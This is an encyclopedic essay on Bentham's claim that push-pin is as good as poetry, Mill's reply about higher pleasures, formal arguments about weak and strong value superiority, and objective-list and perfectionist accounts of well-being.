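# Bentham's push-pin and poetry: whether some pleasures are better than others

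## What Bentham said about push-pin and poetry

English children played push-pin from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth. Each player laid a pin on a table and tried to push it across the other player's pin. Philosophers remember the game because Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher and legal reformer, compared it with poetry. He made the comparison in *The Rationale of Reward* (1825), a book about what governments should reward and how. "Prejudice apart," he wrote, "the game of push-pin is of equal value with" music and poetry. He added that if the game gives more pleasure, it is more valuable than either.

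Most people know the remark in John Stuart Mill's version. In his essay *Bentham* (1838), Mill credited Bentham, without naming the book, with saying "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry". Mill seems to have quoted from memory, and he added the condition, absent from Bentham's sentence, that the two pastimes give the same amount of pleasure. The condition fits Bentham's general principle well enough, but it changes the claim. Mill's version covers only the case in which the two are equal, whereas Bentham denied that either pastime starts with an advantage and went straight on to the case in which push-pin is more valuable. Mill also dropped music, which he himself described as Bentham's favourite amusement throughout his life. Bentham was therefore ranking one of his own chief pleasures level with a child's game. Mill saw this, and called the remark a paradoxical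 way of stating what Bentham would equally have said of the things he most admired.

Bentham made the remark as a utilitarian, someone who holds that the right act or law is the one that does most for the happiness of everyone it affects. A utilitarian needs an account of well-being, or how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Bentham's account was hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. If so, a poem, a law or a friendship is good only so far as it brings pleasure or prevents pain. Hedonists can disagree about what makes one pleasure worth more than another. Readers usually credit Bentham with quantitative hedonism, the view that a pleasure's worth in itself depends only on its amount, meaning its intensity and duration. Mill later held that the kind of pleasure also matters, and other critics deny that pleasure is the only good.

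### The chapter on the arts

In Book III, Bentham discusses what a government ought to do for art and science. He separates pursuits with a practical use, such as medicine and legislation, from those of "amusement and curiosity". Under amusement he puts music, poetry, painting, sculpture, architecture and ornamental gardening, along with amusements of all sorts. Under curiosity he puts heraldry, the study of medals and the knowledge of dead languages, which please fewer people. He considers all of these useful simply because they give pleasure, but only to the people who enjoy them, and only as far as those people enjoy them. He says their value is "exactly in proportion to the pleasure they yield", and that any other ranking among them is fanciful.

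Bentham credited push-pin with two advantages. Everybody can play it, whereas few people relish music and poetry, and it is always innocent, which he would not say of poetry. The poet "always stands in need of something false", he wrote. In his view, poets work by stirring passions and exciting prejudices, and exactness would spoil the effect. If poetry and music do deserve to be preferred to push-pin, he thought, it must be because they gratify the people who are hardest to please. This was a backhanded compliment, since he remarked later in the chapter that being hard to please is nothing to be proud of.

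Mill objected that the complaint about falsehood applies as much to oratory and popular prose as to verse, because any writer who wants readers to feel a truth has to press one point at a time. Bentham himself, in his later books, tried to pack every qualification into the sentence it qualified, and Mill judged the result close to unreadable. Mill's reply is a good answer to the complaint about falsehood, but it doesn't settle the worry about passions, which depends on how poems affect their readers.

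Bentham illustrates that worry with Potemkin, the Russian minister of state, who liked to play solitaire. Readers may smile at this, Bentham says, but the game harms nobody, and the minister was better occupied than if he had sat reading the *Iliad*, working up "ferocious passions" that only tears and blood can satisfy. He also thinks a child building houses of cards is happier than Louis XIV building Versailles, and the child doesn't need other people's suffering or money to do it. Bentham bases these comparisons on consequences, and never claims that an hour of solitaire feels better than an hour of Homer.

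Bentham is hardest on the judges of taste. Joseph Addison, the essayist of *The Spectator*, had ridiculed acrostics, puppet-shows and poems in the shape of eggs. Bentham objects that readers who obeyed Addison lost a pleasure, and those who didn't earned the contempt of their friends. He makes the same complaint about *The Rehearsal*, a satirical comedy by the Duke of Buckingham which David Hume had praised for reforming the taste of its age. Audiences lost plays they had enjoyed, and the playwrights lost their reputation and livelihood. For Bentham, a taste is good only if it is for pursuits that bring some further benefit besides pleasure, and bad only if it is for pursuits that do harm. But he counts only the pleasures critics take away, though they can also lead readers to pleasures they would have missed.

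Bentham concludes that the public in rich and prosperous nations need not pay for the arts of amusement and curiosity, because individuals will always reward them in proportion to the pleasure they give. He thinks a government should do more for the useful arts and sciences by removing obstacles to them, favouring their progress and helping to spread them. The argument about private reward is weak where incomes differ widely, since a rich man may pay more for a slight pleasure than a poor man can pay for a great one. It also takes people's present tastes as given.

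### Adding up the pleasures

To compare push-pin with poetry on Bentham's terms one needs some way of valuing pleasures. He had supplied one decades earlier. Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed in 1780, published in 1789), lists seven circumstances:

1. intensity, or how strong the pleasure is;
2. duration, or how long it lasts;
3. certainty, or how likely it is to come;
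4. propinquity, or how soon it will come;
5. fecundity, the chance that more pleasures will follow it;
6. purity, the chance that pains will not follow it;
7. extent, the number of people it reaches.

Bentham notes that fecundity and purity are, strictly speaking, properties of the act that produces a pleasure and not of the pleasure itself, so later pleasures make the act better without improving the first pleasure. To judge an act, he takes one person, adds up the pleasures it brings at once and afterwards, and subtracts the pains. He then repeats this for everyone affected and works out the overall balance. He did not expect anyone to go through this before every decision, only to keep it in mind.

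Suppose that in one town an evening of push-pin gives 1,000 people 2 units of pleasure each, and an evening of poetry gives 100 people 10 units each. Someone who can enjoy both gets five times as much pleasure from poetry. But push-pin gives the town more pleasure in total, 2,000 units to 1,000, because it reaches more people. If the audience for poetry grew to 200 while push-pin stayed the same, the totals would be equal, which is the case in Mill's paraphrase. At 300 people, poetry would give more, 3,000 units to 2,000.

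The verdict thus depends on how many people have learned to like poems, and teaching can change that number. A Benthamite could therefore support public spending on artistic education while leaving artists to the market. In *Bentham and the Arts*, Julius, Quinn and Schofield (2020) point to Bentham's influence on the introduction of publicly funded art education in Britain at the start of the Victorian era.

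Later effects can also reverse the order. If the evening leaves each of the 100 readers with a lasting taste for verse, worth another 15 units over the following years, poetry's total rises from 1,000 to 2,500 and passes push-pin's 2,000. If the poems also leave each reader with resentments that cause 8 units of pain, the total drops to 1,700, and push-pin is ahead again. Potemkin's *Iliad* is an example of the second case, in which the reading may please at the time but lacks purity.

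The example uses units for convenience, but Bentham had none. Michael Quinn, in *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), cites a manuscript in which Bentham says that pleasure, unlike money, does not divide into parts that one can count. The example therefore shows how the reasoning works, but no one in 1825 could have supplied real figures.

### Some measurements

Researchers have since measured how happy people feel during different activities, though not during push-pin. Bryson and MacKerron (2013) used data from Mappiness, a phone app, in *Are You Happy While You Work?* The app prompted people in the United Kingdom at random moments to mark how happy they felt on a sliding scale, scored from 0 to 100, and then tick what they were doing from a list of 40 options. The data included about 1.6 million responses from 26,700 people. Because the average user responded some 60 times, they could compare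 each person's happiness during an activity with the same person's happiness at other times, which removes the effect of stable differences between cheerful and gloomy people.

Lovemaking came top, with a gain of roughly 14 points. Marie Claire's *33 things that will make you happy (like sex, singing and birdwatching)* gives much smaller gains for quieter pastimes: 3.56 for listening to music, 3.07 for games and puzzles, 2.39 for computer and phone games, and 1.47 for reading. Games therefore scored higher than reading, but they do not outscore the arts in general. Hill Strategies' *Cultural activities, artforms and wellbeing* (2017) summarises a later analysis of Mappiness data by Daniel Fujiwara and George MacKerron. Theatre, dance and concerts ranked second only to lovemaking for happiness in that analysis, while reading came last of six cultural activities.

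These results fit Bentham's refusal to place the arts as a class above games as a class, but they support little beyond that. Mappiness users were young, and their median household income was about double the national figure. The "reading" category includes both poems and household bills. People mostly choose when to read or play, so the average gain among readers is a poor guide to what a reluctant reader would feel, and Fujiwara and MacKerron caution against inferring causes directly. Ratings taken during an activity also leave out its later effects, and Bentham's case against poetry rests largely on those effects.

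### How far the words are Bentham's

The famous sentence reached print indirectly. Bentham wrote the underlying manuscripts in the 1770s, according to Julius and colleagues. His friend and translator Étienne Dumont reworked them in French as the second volume of *Théorie des peines et des récompenses* (1811), and Richard Smith produced the English version, *The Rationale of Reward*, in 1825. In its advertisement, the editor says that he used Dumont's volume as his groundwork, consulted the manuscripts where he could, and marked Dumont's additions "where distinguishable", so any he could not distinguish would be unmarked. Michael Quinn accordingly warns that the book was "not, strictly speaking, written by Bentham", and Schofield, in *Utility and Democracy* (2006), avoids relying on Dumont's versions even though he thinks them brilliant.

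Bedau (2004), in *Bentham's Theory of Punishment*, describes this kind of editing in more detail, but his subject is the companion volume, *The Rationale of Punishment* (1830). Dumont admitted that he had "translated, commented, abridged, or supplied", and Bentham in his correspondence called the *Théorie* Dumont's book, "not mine". Those remarks appear to cover the whole French work, including the push-pin chapter. Bedau also found no evidence that Bentham ever looked at Smith's English text on punishment. That finding may not hold for the volume on reward, whose editor notes that one of Dumont's additions conflicted with Bentham's "present opinions" and answers it.

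There are still fairly good reasons to think the substance is Bentham's. Dumont disagreed with him about taste. Emmanuelle de Champs recounts in Julius and colleagues' volume that Dumont defended literary critics and accepted that taste could be good or bad, so he is unlikely to have invented an attack on that view. Bentham also returned to these ideas in the 1810s, in manuscripts for *Not Paul, but Jesus*, where he wrote that poetry can scarcely exist without exaggeration, and that trap-ball and chess, by filling time innocently, might favour virtue as much as music does. He then gave music some extra credit because its sounds resemble those of entreaty, condolence and other social feelings. However, some of the exact phrasing of the push-pin sentence may be Dumont's or Smith's.

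### Whether Bentham weighed quantity alone

Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the “Quality” of Pleasures*, argues that Bentham, contrary to the standard picture, had no objection to counting quality. Part of the case is sound, since the word "quantity" does not occur in the push-pin chapter. Vergara also points out that Bentham was asking what a pastime is worth to society, whereas Mill, when he later discussed quality, asked what a pleasure is worth to the person who has it. In the example above, push-pin is worth more to society and poetry is worth more to any individual who can enjoy both, and these two claims are consistent.

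The rest of the evidence is weaker. Vergara quotes Bentham's explanation, in the *Introduction*, that he preferred the word "value" to "quantity" because "quantity" leaves out certain circumstances that one must always take into account. But Vergara's quotation omits the words that identify those circumstances, "either of certainty or proximity". Bentham was concerned with how likely and how near a pleasure or pain is, not with differences of kind. Vergara also observes that Bentham lists "quality" among the things to consider in choosing a punishment, but this quality is something like a punishment's special power to reform the offender, which is a matter of its effects.

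Vergara also reads the chapter as saying that the fine arts may be worth more to society than push-pin because they draw idle and energetic men away from war. Bentham does credit the fine arts with this benefit, but he attributes it to "all the arts and sciences, without exception", and his category of amusement includes amusements of every sort. Vergara's quotation uses an ellipsis to join the sentence about poetry and music to a later one about replacing dangerous passions, so "they" seems to mean only poetry and music. In the full text it means all the arts and sciences, and a harmless game can presumably keep a man out of mischief as well as a poem can.

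Bentham recognised different kinds of pleasure. The *Introduction* lists fourteen simple ones, among them the pleasures of sense, skill, piety, imagination and malevolence. But he applies the same method of valuation to pleasure and pain "in whatever shape they appear", and gives no pleasure extra value because of its kind. Vergara accepts that if "quantity" means total value, a consistent utilitarian considers only quantity. In that sense, a subtle or delicate pleasure can outweigh a cruder one if it pleases more.

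## Mill's reply that some pleasures are higher in quality

Bentham would rank a delicate pleasure above a cruder one only if it gave more pleasure in total. In chapter II of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that a hedonist can also value some pleasures more than others because of their kind. Philosophers now call this view qualitative hedonism.

Mill was answering critics who had called hedonism "a doctrine worthy only of swine" because it gives life no higher end than pleasure. Crisp (1997), in *Mill on Utilitarianism*, thinks Mill almost certainly had in mind the essayist Thomas Carlyle, who wrote of a "pig philosophy". The insult is far older than Carlyle, and followers of the Greek hedonist Epicurus had already replied that their accusers were the ones degrading human nature, by supposing that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy.

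That reply shows that people have further pleasures, but not that these are worth more. Earlier utilitarians had mostly argued that the pleasures of the mind last longer, cost less and are safer. Mill thought they had fully proved their case, but he called these benefits "circumstantial advantages". A cheap, safe and lasting drug would share them. He therefore took what he called higher ground, arguing that people judge everything else by quality as well as quantity, so it would be absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone. His higher pleasures are those of intellect, feeling, imagination and moral sentiment, which he ranks above those of mere sensation.

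### The competent judges

Mill would find out which of two pleasures is better in kind by asking people who know both and are equally able to enjoy both. If all or almost all of these competent judges decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority's judgment is final.

Mill thought it an "unquestionable fact" that people who know and can enjoy both kinds of pleasure prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties. He said that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool is better satisfied. He made an exception for people so unhappy that they would swap their lives for almost any other. He attributed the reluctance mainly to a "sense of dignity". Hauskeller (2011),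 in *No Philosophy for Swine*, objects that Mill cannot show a human life to be nobler or more dignified without tacitly using a standard other than pleasure. This objection is related to G. E. Moore's charge that Mill was inconsistent.

Mill distinguishes happiness from contentment, so he can accept that a fool may well be more content than a wise man. A man who wants two things and has both is more content than a man who wants twenty and has fifteen, but he need not have the better life. Mill therefore says it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". Socrates knows both sides of the question, and if the fool disagrees, Mill thinks that is because he knows only his own.

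A follower of Bentham might call a vote a poor way to measure value. Mill replies that we need the same vote to measure quantity, since only people who have felt both of two pains or pleasures can tell us which is more intense. This is a good answer to anyone who trusts reports of intensity but distrusts reports of quality. Bentham had no units of pleasure, so he could not offer a better measure. But the reply shows only that judgments of quantity and quality depend on the same kind of evidence. When a judge prefers an hour of poetry to an hour of push-pin, a quantitative hedonist can still say that the judge got more pleasure from the poetry. Mill needs judges who can set intensity aside and still have a preference, and he doesn't explain how anyone could check that they had done so.

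On Crisp's reading, the judges' preference for a pleasure is evidence that it is better, but doesn't make it better. The judges can therefore be wrong, and it is reasonable to follow the majority because it is more likely to be right. That is plausible if the judges make their mistakes independently. But if they all went to schools that taught them to admire poetry, they may all make the same mistake. Bentham's complaint about the judges of taste was similar.

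Many people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower. Mill says that some of them are weak-willed and take the nearer pleasure while knowing it to be less valuable, just as people ruin their health while knowing that health is the greater good. Others have lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures, an ability Mill compares to "a very tender plant" that soon dies without time, opportunity and company. So someone who chooses push-pin now and then may count as weak-willed, and someone who always chooses it may count as incapable. Mill therefore seems able to disqualify as a judge anyone who disagrees with him.

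The best answer is that one can test for weak will and lost capacity without using the disputed preference as evidence. Weak-willed people tend to regret their choices, and to choose differently when they decide a week ahead. People who have lost the capacity for poetry get little from a poem when they read one. But a woman might still read Keats with understanding and delight, plan an evening of push-pin a week ahead, and never wish afterwards that she had stayed at home with the book. Neither explanation would fit her, so her preference would count against Mill. He would not need his majority rule if qualified judges could never disagree. He doubted whether anyone equally susceptible to both kinds of pleasure had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower", but he offered no evidence beyond his own impression.

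People who prefer poetry must pass the same tests. Crisp quotes Alan Ryan as saying that a philosopher who is a half-hearted sensualist cannot estimate the attractions of debauchery. Crisp answers that he knows philosophers who appreciate physical pleasures perfectly well, though he suspects that Mill may not have been one of them.

### Haydn and the oyster

Mill also considers a much stronger preference, in which the judges would not give up one pleasure "for any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". He says the preferred pleasure's quality then outweighs quantity so much that quantity is "of small account".

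Crisp invented a case that shows why the difference matters. An angel offers a soul in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who has much success and enjoyment and dies at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, which feels only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but never tires of it. The angel will make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. Suppose Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster gets 1. Haydn's total is 77,000, which the oyster passes after 77,000 years, so a quantitative hedonist must recommend the oyster's life if it lasts longer than that.

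Giving Haydn's pleasures extra weight for quality only delays the point when the oyster's total overtakes his. If each unit of his pleasure is worth 1,000 of the oyster's, the oyster needs a little over 77 million years, which the angel will grant. Anyone who thinks Haydn's life is better however long the oyster lives must say that no quantity of oyster pleasure can match Haydn's.

Several scholars, including Crisp, take Mill to hold that any amount of a higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of a lower one. This gives the right answer about Haydn but seems wrong about ordinary life. Kristin Schaupp objects that people would not give up chocolate for more reading, and Hauskeller objects that most would not give up sex for any amount of opera. Davies, in *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures*, points out that people sometimes turn down an evening with friends to stay in with a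 takeaway and television, so on this reading many of us are incompetent judges. Crisp himself finds the view too extreme. He thinks it is rational to give up *Northanger Abbey*, while keeping the rest of Jane Austen, for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure.

Saunders (2016), in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, replies that Mill never committed himself to this view. Mill's sentence about "any quantity" begins with "if", so it applies only when judges refuse every quantity of the other pleasure, and it leaves open how often they do. Elsewhere in the chapter Mill speaks of measuring quality against quantity, which suggests that one can make up for the other. Saunders compares this to judging philosophers by their publications. Edmund Gettier wrote one short, famous paper and little else of note. A committee might reasonably prefer someone with many papers that are only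 slightly worse, but it would not prefer someone whose papers were at the level of an average undergraduate's, however many there were.

Saunders also thinks the chocolate and opera cases are bad tests. Someone who refuses to give up sex for opera may simply want some of each. A fair test compares an amount of one pleasure with an amount of the other, without requiring anyone to give up variety.

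This is a good defence of Mill's "if", but Mill goes on to something that looks very like an assertion. His judges would not become animals for "the fullest allowance of a beast's pleasures". That is a refusal of any quantity, and the judges are refusing a whole way of life. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, builds his reading on this. He suggests that Mill is ranking the pleasure people take in whole ways of living, which Mill calls "modes of existence", and not the pleasures of single activities. Beaumont adapts an example with three lives:

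1. plenty of books and no dessert;
2. plenty of dessert and no books;
3. slightly fewer books than the first life, and as much dessert as the second.

Most people would rank the third life best and the second worst. But if any amount of a higher pleasure were better than any amount of a lower one, the first life would be better than the third, because it has more books. Beaumont's interpretation allows the common ranking. The first and third lives both belong to someone who can read, and a reader may trade a few books for dessert, but no amount of dessert makes up for being unable to read at all.

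Beaumont also gives weight to Mill's phrase "which their nature is capable of". A human judge can experience at most one lifetime of a lower pleasure, so Mill's sentence does not by itself cover an oyster that lives for 77 million years. Beaumont does not claim that this settles what Mill thought. In an 1854 diary entry that Beaumont quotes, Mill put a smaller amount of the higher kind of happiness above a larger amount of the lower kind, without limiting the larger amount to what a human can experience.

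Beaumont's reading makes Mill far more believable, but it also gives him less to say about push-pin. Socrates enjoys both philosophy and his dinner, while the fool enjoys only dinner, so a preference for Socrates's life may again be a preference for having both. Davies imagines a robot with a rich mental life but no bodily pleasures, and says no amount of mental pleasure would persuade him to become it. If people refuse to lose either capacity for any amount of the other, we can't tell from their refusals which capacity is higher. We can conclude that a life with poetry is better than one without, but Bentham had no reason to deny that.

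### Strong and weak superiority

Later philosophers restated Mill's stronger claim without the judges. They begin from the Archimedean property, which goods have if, for any amount of one, some amount of the other is at least as good. The name comes from arithmetic, where adding any positive number to itself enough times will reach or pass any larger number. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, illustrate the property with holidays. You may prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but enough extra days in Copenhagen would presumably change your mind.

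One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some large enough amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Poetry would be strongly superior to push-pin if a single hour of it were better than any amount of push-pin, but only weakly superior if that took a thousand hours.

These ideas became important in population ethics, the study of how good it is for more or fewer people to exist. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) imagined ten billion people with excellent lives, each with a well-being of 100, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each would have twice that total, although their lives would be barely worth living, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes". Anyone who ranks populations by total well-being must therefore prefer the larger one.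 Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people find it hard to accept.

The same problem can arise within one life. In a passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, Parfit compares a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, with a Drab Eternity, an endless life of muzak and potatoes. He says that each drab day would have some value for him, but that no amount of this value could be as good for him as the century. The choice resembles the one between Haydn and the oyster, except that both lives would be Parfit's own. Similarly, James Griffin suggested that enough people with excellent lives might be better than any number with lives barely worth living.

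Griffin preferred weak superiority to strong because strong superiority would mean that even one person at the high level outweighs billions at the low one. Under weak superiority, it can take a large number of excellent lives to outweigh them.

### From Mozart to muzak by small steps

Parfit also described how a world might reach muzak and potatoes gradually. In his version, quoted in the blog post *reflections on repugnant conclusion* (2023), people first lose Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, and so on. Suppose the musical steps are so fine that each kind of music is only slightly worse than the one before. If Mozart is weakly superior to muzak, where does the superiority arise?

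Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if Mozart is weakly superior to muzak, and a series of kinds of music runs from one to the other with each barely worse than the last, then some kind in the series is weakly superior to the next. They assume that the ranking is complete, meaning that of any two things one is at least as good as the other, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose some amount of Mozart is better than any amount of muzak, and Haydn comes next in the series. If Mozart is not weakly superior to Haydn, some amount of Haydn is at least as good as that amount of Mozart, and so is also better than any amount of muzak. Haydn is then weakly superior to muzak, and repeating the argument down the series eventually leads to a kind of music of which some amount is better than any amount of the next. According to Jensen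 (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Rabinowicz is willing to accept this, while Arrhenius takes it as a reason to doubt superiority wherever such a series exists.

A further problem is that weak superiority turns into strong superiority if the values of goods simply add up, as Jensen showed. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proved the same from a weaker assumption, Weak Independence, which holds that if one thing is at least as good as another, then replacing the second with the first in any larger whole gives a whole that is at least as good.

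Cato's proof begins by assuming that *m* hours of poetry are better than any number of hours of push-pin, but that one hour of poetry is not.

1. Because the ranking is complete, there is some number *k* such that *k* hours of push-pin are at least as good as one hour of poetry.
2. Take two hours of poetry and replace one of them with *k* hours of push-pin. By Weak Independence, the result is at least as good.
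3. Replace the other hour of poetry in the same way. The result is again at least as good, so by transitivity 2*k* hours of push-pin are at least as good as two hours of poetry.
4. Repeat this for three hours, four hours and so on up to *m*. Then *mk* hours of push-pin are at least as good as *m* hours of poetry.

But *m* hours of poetry were supposed to be better than any number of hours of push-pin. If they are, one hour of poetry must be too, which is strong superiority.

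Keeping weak superiority separate requires giving up an assumption. Suppose that *m* hours of poetry are worth 6*m*, and *n* hours of push-pin are worth 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ). The first hour of push-pin is then worth 1, the next 0.9, the next 0.81, and the total never reaches 10. The value of a mixture is the sum of the two figures.

| Hours | Worth |
|---|---|
| 1 of poetry | 6 |
| 9 of push-pin | 6.1 |
| 2 of poetry | 12 |
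| 9 of push-pin and 1 of poetry | 12.1 |
| 18 of push-pin | 8.5 |
| any number of push-pin | less than 10 |

Nine hours of push-pin are better than one hour of poetry, but no number of hours of push-pin is better than two hours of poetry, so poetry is weakly but not strongly superior. The first replacement in Cato's proof raises the total value from 12 to 12.1. The second lowers it to 8.5, because nine more hours of push-pin add only 2.4 to the value of the first nine. Weak Independence fails at this second step because whether nine hours of push-pin are as good as an hour of poetry depends on how much push-pin there is already.

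The ceiling of 10 is invented, but Jensen proves that if one good is weakly but not strongly superior to another, the value of the inferior good must have some upper limit. This makes weak superiority a poor way to express Mill's idea of a higher pleasure. Suppose every hour of watching clouds is worth 0.5, however many came before. Twenty hours are worth 10, more than any number of hours of push-pin. Cloud-watching is therefore weakly superior to push-pin, though its first hour is worth half as much as the first hour of push-pin.

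The reason the value diminishes also matters. If players get bored, they get less pleasure, and a quantitative hedonist can accept every figure in the table. But boredom can't explain the oyster's case, because the oyster enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first. One has to say that the pleasure stays the same while its worth shrinks. Griffin wanted to avoid this, since he thought the lesser value could stay constant and still never add up to the greater. The difficulty is worse when the pleasures belong to different people. Jensen objects that the value of a person's life would then depend on how many others live at the same level, and he sees no reason of beneficence for counting one of two equally well-off people for less.

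One could instead keep Weak Independence and accept strong superiority. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that some item in the series must then be strongly superior to the next. Somewhere between Mozart and muzak, an hour of one kind of music would be better than a million lifetimes of music only slightly worse. With populations, one person at some level of well-being would outweigh any number of people just below it.

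Cato mentions that dropping completeness would also block the proof. The proof would fail at its first step, because one could deny that an hour of poetry is better than nine hours of push-pin without accepting that the nine hours are at least as good. But someone choosing between the two may then find that neither is better and that they are not equally good either.

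## The view that pleasure is not the only good

Mill must also explain what makes the higher pleasures better. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a hedonist cannot do this. If the pleasure of poetry is better only because it is more pleasant, Mill agrees with Bentham, but if it is better for any other reason, something besides pleasure is good. In a passage that Vergara quotes, Moore tells anyone who takes the quality of pleasure into account that "you are no longer holding that pleasure alone is good as an end".

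The dilemma is a problem only for hedonists who want to count the quality of pleasures, and Moore had no proof that other hedonists are wrong. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a later chapter of the same book, he said that hedonism is self-evidently false but admitted that he could not prove this.

Vergara thinks Moore misunderstood the word "quality". When Mill wrote in his *System of Logic* that a gallon of water and a gallon of wine differ in quality, he meant only that they differ in something other than amount, not that wine is nobler. Vergara is right about the word, but Mill's judges do rank poetry above push-pin, and Moore can still ask whether they rank by pleasantness or by something else.

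Crisp has a better reply, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report in a note. Mill may have thought that a pleasure's worth depends only on how pleasant it is, and that how pleasant it is depends on its quality as well as its quantity. Poetry would then be better than push-pin because it is more pleasant, and the kind of pleasure it gives would be part of what makes it more pleasant.

Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, gives the example of a woman who drinks lemonade on a hot day and has recently read *Pride and Prejudice*. She prefers the lemonade to tepid water because it is cool and sweet, so quality matters even in a simple bodily pleasure. She says that however long the drink lasted, she would never enjoy it as much as she enjoyed the novel's wit, syntax and characters.

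This avoids Moore's dilemma, but it raises the question of why appreciating wit isn't good in its own right, if wit makes an experience more enjoyable and therefore better. Crisp answers that appreciation without enjoyment is worth nothing to the person. The wit explains why she enjoys the book, but only the enjoyment makes reading it good for her. This answer is consistent, but it makes the rank of poetry depend on the reader. Crisp takes enjoying an experience to be wanting it, while one has it, for the way it feels, so a stronger desire means more enjoyment. He imagines that the angel in his story of Haydn and the oyster alters the soul's desires until it wants the oyster's experiences more than Haydn's, and he accepts that the oyster's life would then be better for that soul. By the same reasoning, push-pin is better for anyone who enjoys it more, which Mill wanted to deny.

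The word "pleasure" also starts to lose its meaning if it covers whatever people prefer. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) agrees that quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy share no distinctive feeling, and that they are alike in being wanted at the time. But he also recalls James Griffin's example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. If "more pleasant" just means "preferred", Freud's torment was the more pleasant state. Parfit advises against stretching the word that far.

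### Two lives with equal pleasure

Suppose that two sisters live equally long and get equal pleasure from life, including any pleasantness that quality adds. Ada spends her free time on push-pin and Clara spends hers on poetry. A hedonist must say that their lives are equally good for them.

Objective-list theorists can disagree, because they hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Parfit's examples include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, losing one's liberty and enjoying sadistic pleasure. On that list, Clara probably has the better life, because she is aware of more beauty.

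Objective-list theorists disagree about what belongs on the list. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, names loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He suggests that knowledge is good for people only when it is an achievement or an exercise of virtue, so listing it separately would count it twice. He leaves open whether aesthetic appreciation belongs on the list. Clara therefore has no automatic advantage over Ada. Push-pin takes two players, and if Ada makes friends over it while Clara reads poetry alone, Ada may have the better life. So someone can accept objective-list theory and still agree with Bentham about push-pin and poetry.

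Perfectionists try to derive the goods from human nature. Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), argues that people are essentially living bodies who can form complex beliefs and carry out complex plans. He concludes that physical health, physical skill, knowledge and achievement are good, and he does not count pleasure as a separate good. On this view, Clara's life is better than Ada's if reading poems exercises her capacities more than push-pin exercises Ada's. It probably does, but a perfectionist has no reason to favour the arts as such. A strong chess player may well exercise more of her mind than someone who skims sentimental verse.

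David Brink reads Mill himself as a perfectionist. He takes the higher pleasures to be activities that exercise a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate, not the feelings those activities cause. This reading explains well why Mill appeals to dignity and why his judges refuse to become fools. It also accepts the second half of Moore's dilemma, because exercising these capacities is then good for more than its pleasantness. But it makes Mill's statement that happiness means pleasure and the absence of pain harder to explain.

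A perfectionist and a list theorist might agree about which things are good but disagree about why. In Crisp's example, a perfectionist thinks accomplishment is good because it perfects a person's nature, while a list theorist thinks it is good simply because it is accomplishment. Fletcher contrasts the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, with the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them.

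Perfectionists can thus explain why poetry deserves a place, but they have to say which human capacities count. Forging banknotes, for example, takes skill and planning, and only humans do it. Crisp also asks why, if value lies in fulfilling one's potential, anyone thinks Mozart achieved more than a mouse that excelled as much by the standards of mice. Perfectionists can reply that Mozart's capacities were worth more, but then they are ranking capacities by some standard other than how fully they are used.

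### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Hedonists often argue by imagining someone who has knowledge and is aware of beauty but gets no enjoyment from either and has no wish to continue. They find nothing good in this, and conclude that all the value comes from enjoyment. Parfit replies that the argument assumes a whole is worth only the sum of its parts. Knowledge and awareness of beauty may be worthless without enjoyment and still add value when combined with it, just as a lock is useless without its key but still helps to secure a door.

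He then describes a hybrid theory, without committing himself to it, on which it is good for someone to have knowledge, rational activity, love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. Neither enjoyment nor a worthwhile object has much value without the other. On this view, Clara does well because she enjoys poems that are worth enjoying, while a bored scholar who knows the same poems gains little or nothing.

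Parfit says that on this theory pleasure in many other kinds of object has no value. If push-pin is one of them, Ada's lifetime of delight in it is worth nothing to her, which is very hard to believe. A milder version would give some worth to any harmless pleasure. It could multiply enjoyment by the worth of its object. If poetry has a worth of 3 and push-pin a worth of 1, then 10 units of enjoyment are worth 30 to Clara and 10 to Ada. The bored scholar still gets nothing. But Ada would match Clara if she enjoyed her game three times as much, so this version supports only a limited preference for poetry.

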